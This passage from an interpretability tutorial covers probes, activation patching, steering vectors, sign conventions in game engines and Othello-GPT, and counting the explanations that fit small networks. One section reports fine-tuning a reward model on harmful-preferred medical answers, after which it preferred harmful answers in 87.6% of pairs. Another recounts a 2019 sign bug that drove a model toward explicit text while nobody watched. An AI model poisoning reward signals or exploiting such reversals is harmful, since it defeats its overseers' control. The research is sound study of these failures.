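These results are less damaging to autoencoders than they look. A direction counted as "close" to its starting direction if their cosine similarity was at least 0.8, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and fact editing to roughly 0.6. Learning the directions evidently matters, but it is still concerning that a random dictionary scores about 0.6 at editing facts.

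Their results on artificial data are harder to dismiss because they knew the right answer. They built activations from 3,200 known features. About 20 were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones. The best design recovered 43%. If a model's objective depended on a rarely active concept, an autoencoder could reconstruct the activations well and still leave that concept out.

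### The checks in order

An analyst who has used a probe to find the cheese's location in a network can first run the same probe on the input and on an untrained copy of the network. If the probe does equally well on either, its success is not evidence of anything training produced. The copy's random weights should have the same mean and spread as the trained ones. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, copies made this way resembled the trained model more closely than the model's actual starting weights did, so they are a harder baseline to beat.

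The next check is a control task that tests for the most plausible shortcut. If the cheese is usually near the top right, a probe can do well by always guessing that region. The analyst can shuffle the cheese's locations among mazes that have it in the same region and measure how much the probe's score drops. Passing both checks shows that training made the information accessible and that the probe is reading it rather than guessing from the region.

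The analyst then has to separate the cue from the outcome that accompanied it in training, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin and the end of the level. They also ran a real version of the red-door problem, training an agent to reach a yellow line and then offering it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more to it than shape. The comparison should include an agent that cannot see the object, because otherwise coins collected in passing would be counted as coins pursued. This check needs no access to the internals, and it showed that the CoinRun agent was not pursuing the coin.

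If the agent does go out of its way for the object, information about the object must affect its choice, but perhaps not through the part that the analyst found. Checking whether the agent uses that part requires a causal test, in which the analyst changes it and watches what the agent does. Hilton and colleagues did this for hazards. When they edited the network to ignore its saw feature, the share of levels it failed because of saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures barely changed. This is good evidence that the policy used the feature. The share was 32.20% when they made the saws invisible to the original network, so the edited network probably had other ways of detecting them.

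They made no such edit for coins. In ordinary levels it might have revealed little, because an agent that runs to the right will reach the coin whether or not it can recognise one. The test would have to use levels with the coin somewhere else and measure the agent's route, because a change in the value estimate alone would show only that the estimate depends on the coin.

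## Change the part and watch: what interventions show and when they mislead

An intervention changes one part of the network and keeps the input the same. The agent in the maze with red doors uses *r*, the side of the nearest red object, and ignores *d*, the door's side. If an analyst sets *r* to zero, the total that decides the turn is never positive, so the agent always goes left. When an intervention changes the behaviour, the cause can't be something that merely accompanied the altered part in training, so the result is stronger evidence than a probe's score.

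Deleting a part tests whether the output depends on it for a particular input. Deleting *r* makes no difference when the red object is on the left, because the agent goes left without it. Patching tests whether a part carries the difference between two inputs. If an analyst copies *r* = +1 from a maze with a red object on the right into a run with one on the left, the agent turns right. Steering tests only whether pushing the activations in some direction changes the behaviour. Adding 3 to *r* sends the agent right in every maze, but *r* is then 2 or 4, which no maze produces. Deletion has a similar problem, since it sets *r* to zero and *r* is normally −1 or +1.

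### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, intervened on one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5-by-5 block of squares. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner forked, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances involving the cheese were enough to predict the outcome in 82.4% of mazes. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for walking distance.

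About halfway through the network is a layer with 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers moved the cheese around, looked at the grids and picked out 11 channels whose activations followed it. This is the kind of evidence a probe gives. They then replaced those channels' activations with ones from another maze. Across 200 mazes, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The 11% measures how much the replacement disturbs the choice for reasons other than the cheese's location.

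Editing a single activation could also redirect the mouse. The researchers took one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a channel that tracked cheese, and set it to 5.5. The mouse then often, though not always, went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

Researchers tested whether they could steer a maze-solving network to a target square by editing channels that track cheese. They removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading straight to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The edits don't account for all of this, because the unedited network already favours squares on the way to the corner. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so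 other parts of the network probably track cheese too.

Mini and colleagues also made a "cheese vector" for each maze, which is the layer's activations with the cheese present minus its activations without it, both with the mouse at its starting square. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese at the fork. Adding it had no effect.

The way the vector is built suggests a reason. At the starting square, the two edits give

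*C* − (*C* − *N*) = *N*

*C* + (*C* − *N*) = 2*C* − *N*

Subtracting the vector produces exactly the activations of the same maze without cheese, so the later layers behave as if there were none. This fits the finding that subtraction often had the same effect as preventing the network from detecting the cheese. Adding the vector, however, may produce activations that don't match any maze, and if the network has already detected the cheese, a stronger signal might not change the route.

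That explanation is plausible but unproven, and subtracting a vector doesn't always have a larger effect than adding it. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. An analyst who had only added the cheese vector, or only subtracted the corner vector, could have wrongly concluded that the vector was irrelevant.

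### A patch that opens a new path

The maze researchers replaced whole channels, but a feature is often a direction spread across many units. So analysts also patch along a single direction and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this kind of patching can make a direction look important when the network doesn't normally use it.

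Their toy network takes a number *x* and returns it. With the units reordered, its three hidden units are (*x*, 0, *x*), and

output = 1 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 0 × *h*₃ = *x*

The first unit carries the number to the output. The second is always zero, although the output would change if it became active. The third varies with the input, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the output.

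Suppose *h* is the activations in the run to be changed, *h*′ is those from another run, and *v* is a direction with length one. Patching along *v* gives

*h* + [(*h*′ − *h*) · *v*]*v*

Suppose the first run has *x* = 1 and the other has *x* = 5, and let *v* = (0, 1, 1)/√2. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4). The dot product of that difference with *v* is 4/√2, and multiplying by *v* gives (0, 2, 2). Adding this to the first run's activations gives patched units of (1, 2, 3), so the output is 1 + 4 + 0 = 5.

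This is what the network returns when *x* = 5, so an analyst might wrongly report that the network stores *x* in *v*. In fact, *v* combines the silent unit *h*₂ with the unread unit *h*₃, and neither affects the output in ordinary runs. The patch takes the difference between the runs from *h*₃ and puts part of it into *h*₂, creating a path that the network doesn't normally use. If the analyst instead replaces both units with their values from the other run, the activations become (1, 0, 5) and the output stays at 1, even though this patch covers every direction in the pair, including *v*.

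Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using sentences like the one about John giving Mary a bottle of milk. Earlier researchers had traced the signal for which name came first to attention heads in layers 7 and 8, and found no significant contribution from layer 8's feed-forward block. Makelov and colleagues searched that block for a direction that, when patched, would make the model act as if the names had been swapped. They ran the same search on the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

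| What they patched | Reduction in the logit gap between the names | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without the part that the block's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

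A reduction of 100% removes the model's average preference for the right name, and anything higher reverses it. Patching the direction in the block removed nearly half of the preference, but patching the whole block slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect disappeared once the researchers removed the part of it that the output weights ignore. The block has 3,072 hidden units and only 768 outputs, so these weights ignore at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions. In the residual stream, by contrast, patching either the direction or the whole stream had a large effect.

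The same problem can affect edits to a model's weights. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple kind of weight edit. This could explain why other researchers were able to change a fact in a language model by editing layers that did not seem to store it.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) don't dispute the arithmetic, but they reject the word "illusion". They think such patches reveal real facts about how a network represents information, and point out that one can describe the toy network as computing *x* − *x* + *x*.

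To see this, let *a* = *h*₂ + *h*₃ and *b* = *h*₃ − *h*₂. Then 2*h*₂ = *a* − *b*, so the output is *h*₁ + *a* − *b*. In an ordinary run, *h*₁, *a* and *b* all equal *x*. The patch raises *a* from 1 to 5 and leaves *b* at 1, so the output is 1 + 5 − 1 = 5. On this description, *a* influences the output in every run, but in ordinary runs *b* cancels its effect.

Makelov and colleagues already conceded that the labels in their toy network are artificial, since rotating the axes swaps the units' roles. They argue that real models are different because the rotation would have to mix separate components, such as a feed-forward block and the residual stream. Their results also suggest that a direction of this kind exists in almost any block between two communicating components. They find it implausible that so many blocks contain real signals that happen to cancel.

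Wu and colleagues also object to the check that removes the part of a direction that the output ignores. In the toy network, *h*₁ is clearly the right answer, with direction (1, 0, 0). The check reduces this direction to (0.2, 0.4, 0), and patching along the reduced direction raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the check appears to reject the correct unit.

However, the 1.8 comes from a direction with length less than one. When that direction is rescaled to length one, the patch gives 5 and *h*₁ passes. The misleading direction also passes, because a network with one output reads only one direction, (1, 2, 0)/√5, and that is what remains of either candidate. The check therefore can't distinguish the right direction from the misleading one in the toy network. It is more useful in GPT-2's block, where the weights read hundreds of directions.

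The evidence from GPT-2 is also in dispute. Wu and colleagues consider a patch that flips at most 4.2% of predictions a failure to find anything, because the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right and their own methods have scored around 85% on another task. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so three parts that each removed half of the preference would together reliably change the answer. Nobody has settled how often the effect is large enough to matter. But even if Wu and colleagues are right about the name, the toy patch gives *h*₂ a value that no input produces, so it shows what the network can do in that state, not how it normally computes its answer.

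### When deleting a part changes nothing

Deletion can make the opposite mistake when a backup component takes over, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, illustrate it with a part *x* that copies an input *u*, followed by a part *f* that can respond to both:

*y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*)

Suppose *f* is zero when *x* equals *u*, and equals *u* otherwise. With an input of 3, the output is 3 + 0 = 3. After someone deletes *x*, the output is 0 + 3 = 3. The deletion doesn't change the output, even though *x* supplied all of it in the ordinary run.

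Deleting *x* also leaves the output unchanged if *f* always equals −*x*. The output is 3 − 3 = 0 before the deletion and 0 after it. Here, though, *x* has no net influence, because *f* cancels its contribution. An analyst can tell the two cases apart by recording *f* in the ordinary run, where it is 0 if *f* is a backup and −3 if it is an eraser. The analyst can also delete *x* while holding *f* at its ordinary value. The output then falls by 3 in both cases, so this test measures the direct contribution of *x* but doesn't show whether anything normally cancels it.

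Partial erasure seems to be common in language models even when nobody interferes with them. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to add partly opposite vectors. Their cosine similarity averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means perpendicular. This means a layer reverses only some of what the previous layer added, but even −0.1 would be very unlikely between random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions.

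This pattern emerges during training. In one model, OLMo 7B, it was absent early on and had begun to appear by about a fifth of the way through. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction, cancelling changes in some directions almost completely and reinforcing changes in a smaller set of directions.

Deleting a layer's contribution also removes the correction that later layers would have made, so the final output may change less than the size of the contribution suggests. Patrawala and colleagues propose that these corrections also help explain why steering often needs very large additions. They did not find this pattern of correction in GPT-2, so the size of an intervention's effect in GPT-2 may be a poor guide to the size of its effect in newer models.

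### Several directions, one behaviour

Even a steering vector that works reliably may not be the direction the model uses. In the toy network, adding (1, 0, 1), (0, 0.5, 0) or (1, 0, 7) to the hidden units raises the output by exactly 1. Only (1, 0, 1) is the change a larger input would cause.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this point about language models in general. For small changes, let *J* be the matrix that gives each logit's response to each activation. If *n* is a direction that the logits ignore, then *Jn* = 0 and

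*J*(*v* + *n*) = *Jv*

No test of the outputs could then distinguish *v* from *v* + *n*. The argument requires directions that don't affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer that these exist because activations vary mainly along a few dimensions, but they acknowledge that they did not verify the connection. The inference can fail, as it does in the toy network, where *h*₂ never varies but the output is more sensitive to it than to any other unit.

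The experiments added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness. Classifiers gave the text similar scores with and without these additions, but the additions did change the logits. For formality in Llama 3.1 8B, steering moved the logits by a distance of 119, and a perpendicular addition of the same length moved them by a further 64. For truthfulness in a Qwen model, the figures were 113 and 118. The experiments therefore support a more limited conclusion, that quite different vectors can look alike when the analyst measures behaviour coarsely.

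There is also evidence that such vectors are not all interchangeable. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained single vectors to improve language models' mathematics. They then trained a second vector at each of two layers of a Qwen model, requiring it to be perpendicular to the original vector at that layer. Neither new vector performed as well as the original.

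Results on refusal fall between these positions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions that influence refusal independently, though those found later had weaker effects. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) reports that steering vectors from different training methods had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 but acted through circuits that overlapped by about 90%.

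A more extreme case comes from an informal experiment in 2024. A researcher started with a vector that made a small Qwen model answer in computer code, then searched for others with the same effect, each perpendicular to all the previous ones. Hundreds of them worked. Most of them could have contained only a small share of any single "true" code direction, because the squared cosines between one direction and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so at most 11 of the vectors could have a cosine of 0.3 or more with it. The new vectors were also much longer than the original, and the ones the researcher shortened to its length no longer made the model write code. They may have worked by pushing the model into states it would not otherwise reach.

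Researchers can also mislabel what a steering vector does. Sinii and colleagues found that adding a vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one. The vector mainly made the model start its answer with the word "To", though it would have been natural to call it a reasoning direction based on the accuracy gain alone. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, with no steering, raised accuracy by 10–11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

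### Making an intervention harder to misread

Replacement values should come from real runs where possible. The analyst also needs a control like the one in the maze study, taken from an input that agrees on the fact being tested but differs in other ways. It also helps to compare the patched activations with their ordinary range. In the toy network, this comparison shows that *h*₂ = 2 is out of range. In a large model, passing this check is only partly reassuring, because every activation can be within its usual range even when no input produces the combination.

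The analyst should then patch each component separately, and the whole group together. If patching one direction has a large effect but patching the group that contains it has none, as in GPT-2's feed-forward block, the single patch probably works by disrupting effects that normally cancel out. Small effects from separate patches are harder to interpret, because a backup may be compensating for each patched component. Patching several suspected backups at once can reveal a joint effect that no single patch shows.

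Testing a steering vector at one strength is not enough. The analyst can add and subtract small multiples of the vector, increase them gradually, and compare the results with those for random vectors of the same length. A steady change in behaviour within the normal range of activations is better evidence than a sudden change at an extreme strength. If steering fails, the model may still represent the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that steering is unreliable because the model's representation is too complex for a single direction to capture.

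Finally, the analyst has to repeat the intervention on inputs outside the range where they first found the effect. Mini and colleagues had less success redirecting the mouse as the mazes got larger. Some effects, like that of the thermostat's silent unit, appear only outside the original range.

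## Find the sign: is the quantity sought or avoided

An analyst can show that a quantity affects a model's choices without knowing whether the model seeks or avoids it. The rewired thermostat depends on the distance from 20 degrees just as much as the working one does.

Part of the question is only about notation. Suppose an agent gives three routes scores of 5, 2 and 1 and takes the highest. If we multiply the scores by −1 and say that it takes the lowest, it still takes the first route:

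argmax *R* = argmin (−*R*)

In Mindermann and Armstrong's example, the same machine can be described as a planner that maximizes a reward or as a planner that minimizes the opposite reward. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, so no experiment could favour either. The opposite rewards cause no error as long as each stays paired with its own planner.

The error comes from taking the reward from one description and the planner from the other. An analyst who finds −5, −2 and −1 inside the agent, and assumes it takes the route with the highest number, will predict the third route. To send the agent down the second route, the analyst might then replace −2 with 10, which would make that route the least attractive of the three.

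Raising an option's stored number makes the model either more or less likely to choose that option, and which of these happens is a fact about the model that doesn't depend on notation.

### A game program that picks the lower number

Suppose a program plays White and looks two moves ahead. White can play *a* or *b*, and then Black replies. Higher results are better for White, so Black picks the reply with the lowest one:

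| White's move | Possible results for White | Result after Black's best reply | The same result for Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | +3 or −1 | −1 | +1 |
| *b* | +1 or +2 | +1 | −1 |

White should play *b*, which guarantees +1. Many programs store a position's value from the point of view of the player who moves next, which is Black after White's move. The program stores +1 for *a* and −1 for *b*, and correctly picks *b*, which has the lower value. Someone who read the stored values as White's would conclude that the program was trying to lose.

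Programmers store values this way because one rule then serves both players:

value of a position = the largest of −(value of the next position) over all legal moves

After *a*, Black chooses +1 over −3. After *b*, Black chooses −1 over −2. White then reverses the signs of these two values and compares −1 with +1. This method is called negamax. The older method, minimax, usually scores every position from White's point of view (Chessprogramming wiki).

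If somebody wants this program to play *a* and writes +5 into its slot, the program still plays *b* because it reads +5 as −5 for White. Writing −5 instead would make it play *a*.

A single program can use both conventions. In the forum thread *score from White's perspective, or engine's perspective?*, a chess programmer describes scoring positions from White's side in the deeper evaluation functions and from the moving side's at the interface with the search. People do misread such scores. In *Stockfish's cp number boggles me here*, the chess.com user iamrohn could not understand why the engine Stockfish gave a score of +1225 (in hundredths of a pawn) when White was about to lose the queen. After Black took the queen, the score was −1182. It was Black's turn before the capture and White's turn after it, so both scores meant that Black was about 12 pawns ahead.

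You can find out which convention a program uses by giving it a position whose value is obvious. If White has an extra queen, the score should be clearly positive with White to move. If it becomes clearly negative when only the turn changes, the program scores from the moving side's point of view.

### Mine and yours in Othello

Trained networks can adopt a relative point of view without anyone designing it. In the board game Othello, players capture the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line and flipping them to their own colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained to predict legal next moves from lists of moves, with no description of the board. A non-linear probe could still read the state of the board from the model's activations, while linear probes did poorly, so the network seemed to store the board in a complicated form.

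In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe and changed the labels. Late in the network, a linear probe for "black", "white" or "empty" was right about 75% of the time, compared with about 62% for always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the current player's colour, was right 99.6% of the time.

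A little arithmetic shows why the labels mattered so much. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the current player and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Then

colour = *m* × *t*

where +1 is black and −1 is white. A linear probe can add *m* and *t* but can't multiply them, which is the same obstacle that stopped the linear probe from detecting when exactly one of two lights was on. It can still find the empty squares, because they are empty from either side.

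An analyst who looked only at Black's turns could label the "mine" direction "black" and never find a counterexample, but on White's turns that label would be wrong for every disc on the board.

Nanda and Lee's team also tested the direction by pushing the activations for one square towards "mine" or "yours" in 1,000 unfinished games, as if the disc had changed sides. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and found an average of 2.72 errors without the push and 0.10 with it. This is strong evidence that they had the sign right, since a reversed label would have pushed the square the wrong way.

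Nanda and colleagues compared the probe's direction for an empty square with what the first layer's attention heads write when somebody plays there. The average cosine similarity was −0.862, so "empty" and "played" are largely the same direction with opposite signs. An analyst could name the direction either way, but would have to remember which sign means "empty" when adding or subtracting it.

Different networks seem to learn similar board representations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models trained on the game learned the layout of the board, with very similar features. But "mine" marks only a point of view in Othello-GPT, which was trained on games of random legal moves and so had no reason to prefer moves that win discs.

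### Parts that push against the model's own answer

One part of a model can also have the opposite sign from the model's overall behavior. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 Small supplies the missing name in sentences like the earlier one, where John gives a bottle of milk to Mary. Over many such sentences, the model gives the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the other name's on average, and the correct name has the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

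Working backwards from the output, they replaced each attention head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, which removed the head's information about the answer. Patching any of three heads made the logit gap between the names much smaller, while patching either 10.7 or 11.10 (the first number is the layer) made it much larger. In ordinary use, those last two heads were lowering the model's confidence in the right answer.

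Wang and colleagues used the name "negative name-mover heads" for attention heads that lower the score of the name they attend to, whereas the helpful name-mover heads raise it. To check this, they calculated what a head would write if it attended only to one name. For the helpful heads, that name was among the five tokens raised most more than 95% of the time. For the negative heads, it was among the five tokens lowered most 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

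An analyst who saw head 10.7 attend to "Mary" might label it "finds the answer", and one who saw it lower the logit for "Mary" might suspect that the model was avoiding the right name. Both conclusions would be wrong, even though the observations are correct. Language models can make this kind of mistake too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of the circuit by OpenAI's GPT-5, which lists head 10.7 as a "subject suppressor". The subject is John, the wrong answer, and suppressing John would widen the gap, whereas the head narrows it.

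McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that across ordinary text the head mainly stops the model from repeating itself. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 detects that prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When they removed everything the head does except this, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. Deleting the head made the model's predictions worse on average, so the head is useful overall even though it lowers the logit of the right answer in the sentences about Mary and John.

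Nobody knows for certain why training produces such heads. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model hedge, so that it avoids a high loss when it is wrong. The usual training loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If only two tokens are plausible, raising the probability of the more likely one from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss by 0.009 when that token comes next and raises it by 2.3 when the other does. If the more likely token comes next 99% of the time, the extra confidence raises the average loss.

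McDougall and colleagues found some support for this, since head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence while most heads increase it. (In one sentence of their appendix, they write that removing the head makes the model underconfident, which appears to be a sign error.) But they also considered that the heads might form only to correct naive copying by earlier layers, with better-calibrated confidence as a side effect. A third possibility is that the heads compensate for a design in which the model uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them. That can't be the whole explanation, because weaker versions of these heads also appear in models without that design.

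Negative heads also complicate deletion experiments. If an analyst deletes the helpful heads, the negative ones have less to suppress, so their contribution rises towards zero and the gap between the names partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads. These heads look like backups that now widen the gap, but they are only narrowing it less than before. An automatic search that keeps only the parts with a positive effect will miss the negative heads.

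### The same reward direction, the opposite preference

If the sign of a single part can mislead, one might hope to settle the matter at the last step, where a network turns its activations into a choice. Reward models are a good place to try, because they end in a single score. If *h* is the final activation vector for a response and *w* is the vector that reads it, then

score = *w* · *h* = ‖*w*‖ ‖*h*‖ cos *α*

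where *α* is the angle between them. The score is positive when the angle is less than 90° and negative when it is more.

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained a leading open reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. They then tested it on 799 new pairs on subjects including law, careers and home safety. The model never scored the harmful answer higher before the extra training, but did so in 87.6% of pairs afterwards.

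The extra training moved the activations but barely changed *w*, the "reward direction", where someone might have looked for the change. The vector turned by less than half a degree, and its length stayed almost the same. Before the extra training, activations for sound answers averaged 77.9° from *w*, and those for harmful answers averaged 92.8°. The training pulled the two groups close together and left the harmful ones nearer to *w* by just over one degree, which was enough to reverse most of the preferences.

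Pulling the two groups together was not enough to cause the reversal. Puri and Prakash trained another copy to prefer the politer of two sound answers. Its groups also ended up about one degree apart, but they kept their original order, and it scored the harmful answer higher in only 9.5% of pairs. The reversal also has limits. Models trained to prefer harmful medical or financial advice lost 7 to 11 points of accuracy on the safety questions in a standard benchmark, but they still mostly preferred the safe answer. They had probably learned to favour something narrower than harm in general, such as bad advice that sounds plausible.

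### Reversing an objective, on purpose and by accident

If an analyst could find the part of a network that holds its objective, it should be possible to reverse it. One researcher tried this on a small reinforcement learning agent without knowing where the objective was. The plan was to train the agent for a long time on one reward, *A*, until it knew its environment well, and then to train it on a different reward, *B*. Since the agent already understood the environment, the second round of training should mostly have changed what it was trying to do. If *M*_A and *M*_B are the lists of weights after each round, the researcher subtracted the second round's changes from the first model:

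*M*_A − (*M*_B − *M*_A) = 2*M*_A − *M*_B

The researcher hoped the resulting agent would try to minimise *B*. Subtracting the changes also damaged the agent's general competence, so the researcher retrained it briefly on *A* to let any tendency to minimise *B* show, but none appeared.

The researcher concluded that the experiment had assumed, without justification, that objectives depend linearly on weights, so that reversing a change in the weights reverses the change in the objective. This assumption fails even for a signal that passes through just two weights in a row, because its strength depends on their product. Suppose both weights start at 0.1 and training on *B* raises them to 1.1. The product goes from 0.01 to 1.21. Subtracting the change from the starting weights makes each of them −0.9. Their product is then 0.81, so the pull towards *B* is much stronger than it was at the start.

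The second round must also have changed more than the objective. It could have altered the agent's habits or which parts of the environment it represented in detail, and subtracting the changes would have disturbed these too. So the failure is not evidence that the agent lacked an objective or that *B* had no influence on it.

OpenAI researchers had already reversed an objective successfully, by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes training a language model to continue stories in a positive and happy way. People compared its continuations, a reward model learned from their choices, and training raised the model's reward *r*. A penalty, *βK*, kept the text close to ordinary language, where *K* measures how far the model had drifted from the original one. The intended score was

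*r* − *βK*

A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward. Normally that would have produced gibberish, but the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty too. The description fits a pair of errors, one that reversed the whole score and one that reversed the penalty inside it:

−(*r* + *βK*) = −*r* − *βK*

The two reversals cancel for the penalty but not for the reward, so training pushed the model towards fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The instructions told people to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

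Training could reliably find the worst text only if the reward tracked people's judgements fairly well. An analyst who examined only the reward model might therefore have found nothing wrong with it, because the mistake was in how the training code used its output.

### Following the sign to the choice

An analyst can start by tracing the quantity through the network and counting reversals. A reversal occurs when an increase in one part lowers the next, and an even number of reversals along a path leaves the direction unchanged. The trace has to end at the difference between the model's options. In the game program, the trace runs from the stored value through one reversal to a rule that picks the highest result, so a higher stored value makes a move less likely. Large networks have many paths with different signs, and an analyst who follows only one may find a negative head and miss the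 helpful heads.

Raising and lowering the stored quantity tests the combined effect of all the paths after that point. If the model seeks the quantity, raising it for one option should make the model choose that option more often, and lowering it should make the model choose that option less often. Both tests are necessary, since subtracting Mini and colleagues' cheese vector changed the mouse's route but adding it did not. The tests should also start from several values. A thermostat heats a cold room and cools a hot one, so an analyst who tested it only at 15 degrees would report that it seeks heat. With relative representations like Othello-GPT's, the analyst has to repeat the test from the other player's side.

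The last check is to observe how the whole model behaves without intervention. The analyst writes down how the model would behave if it sought the quantity and how it would behave if it avoided it, then sets up a situation in which the two behaviors differ. For the maze agent, the analyst could place a red object a few steps off its route and provide a second route that stays well away from the object. This check can take very little effort. In the 2019 experiment, anyone who read a few of the model's continuations could have seen that something was wrong, and the raters were reading them throughout. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* suggests letting any rater halt the training.

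## Compare the algorithms that fit the same network

An analyst may have named a network's parts correctly, shown that the network uses them and found their signs, and still be wrong about how they work together. Take an agent that enters a room when exactly one of two lights is on. If *a* and *b* are the brightness of the lights, each 0 or 1 in training, either of these calculations gives the right answer:

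difference = |*a* − *b*|

total = ReLU(*a* + *b*) − 2 × ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1)

Both calculations equal 1 when exactly one light is on and 0 otherwise. With both lights on, the second gives 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. But if someone dims both lights to 0.5, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. An agent that looks for lights that differ would stay out of the room, while one that looks for a total brightness of 1 would go in. Both descriptions fit the agent's behavior on the four training combinations, so an analyst who had tested only those could not tell which was correct.

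### Two routes to a mechanism

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways researchers look for a mechanism. They can find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts, or propose an algorithm and then search the network for it.

Researchers who start with a circuit can judge it by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers:

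circuit error = 1 − (inputs with the same answer / all inputs)

Researchers who start with an algorithm use interchange intervention accuracy, a form of patching in which they predict the result of each patch from the algorithm. Suppose the proposed algorithm for the two lights computes *P*, whether at least one light is on, and *Q*, whether both are on, then answers "*P* and not *Q*". With one light on, *P* is true and *Q* is false, so the answer is yes. If we replace *Q* with its value from a case with both lights on, *Q* becomes true and the answer changes to no.

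The analyst then does the same to the network. If some group of neurons is supposed to hold *Q*, the analyst copies their activations from the run with both lights on into the run with one light on, and checks whether the network now answers no. Two lights have four combinations, so there are 16 ways to choose a run to copy from and a run to copy into. The interchange intervention accuracy for *Q* is the share of these pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. If they agree on 14 of the 16, the accuracy is 87.5%.

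### Counting the explanations of small networks

Méloux and colleagues asked whether a perfect score on either measure leaves only one possible explanation. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first learned the two-light rule, known as XOR, and had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They ran every possible circuit as if it were a separate network and found 85 with zero circuit error. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations and the gates feeding into it. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543. When they started from algorithms instead, they tried only two candidates and found 159 ways to locate them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. This count includes only "minimal"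 mappings, so nested versions of the same mapping aren't counted separately.

They repeated the search on many networks of different sizes:

| | Starting from circuits | Starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of explanations, 2 neurons per hidden layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median number of explanations, 5 neurons per hidden layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |
| Networks with exactly one explanation | None | Under 2% |

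The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the researchers considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Adding noise to the inputs during training roughly halved the number of perfect circuits, but the total number of readings rose from about 107,000 to 285,000.

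### How many of these are real rivals

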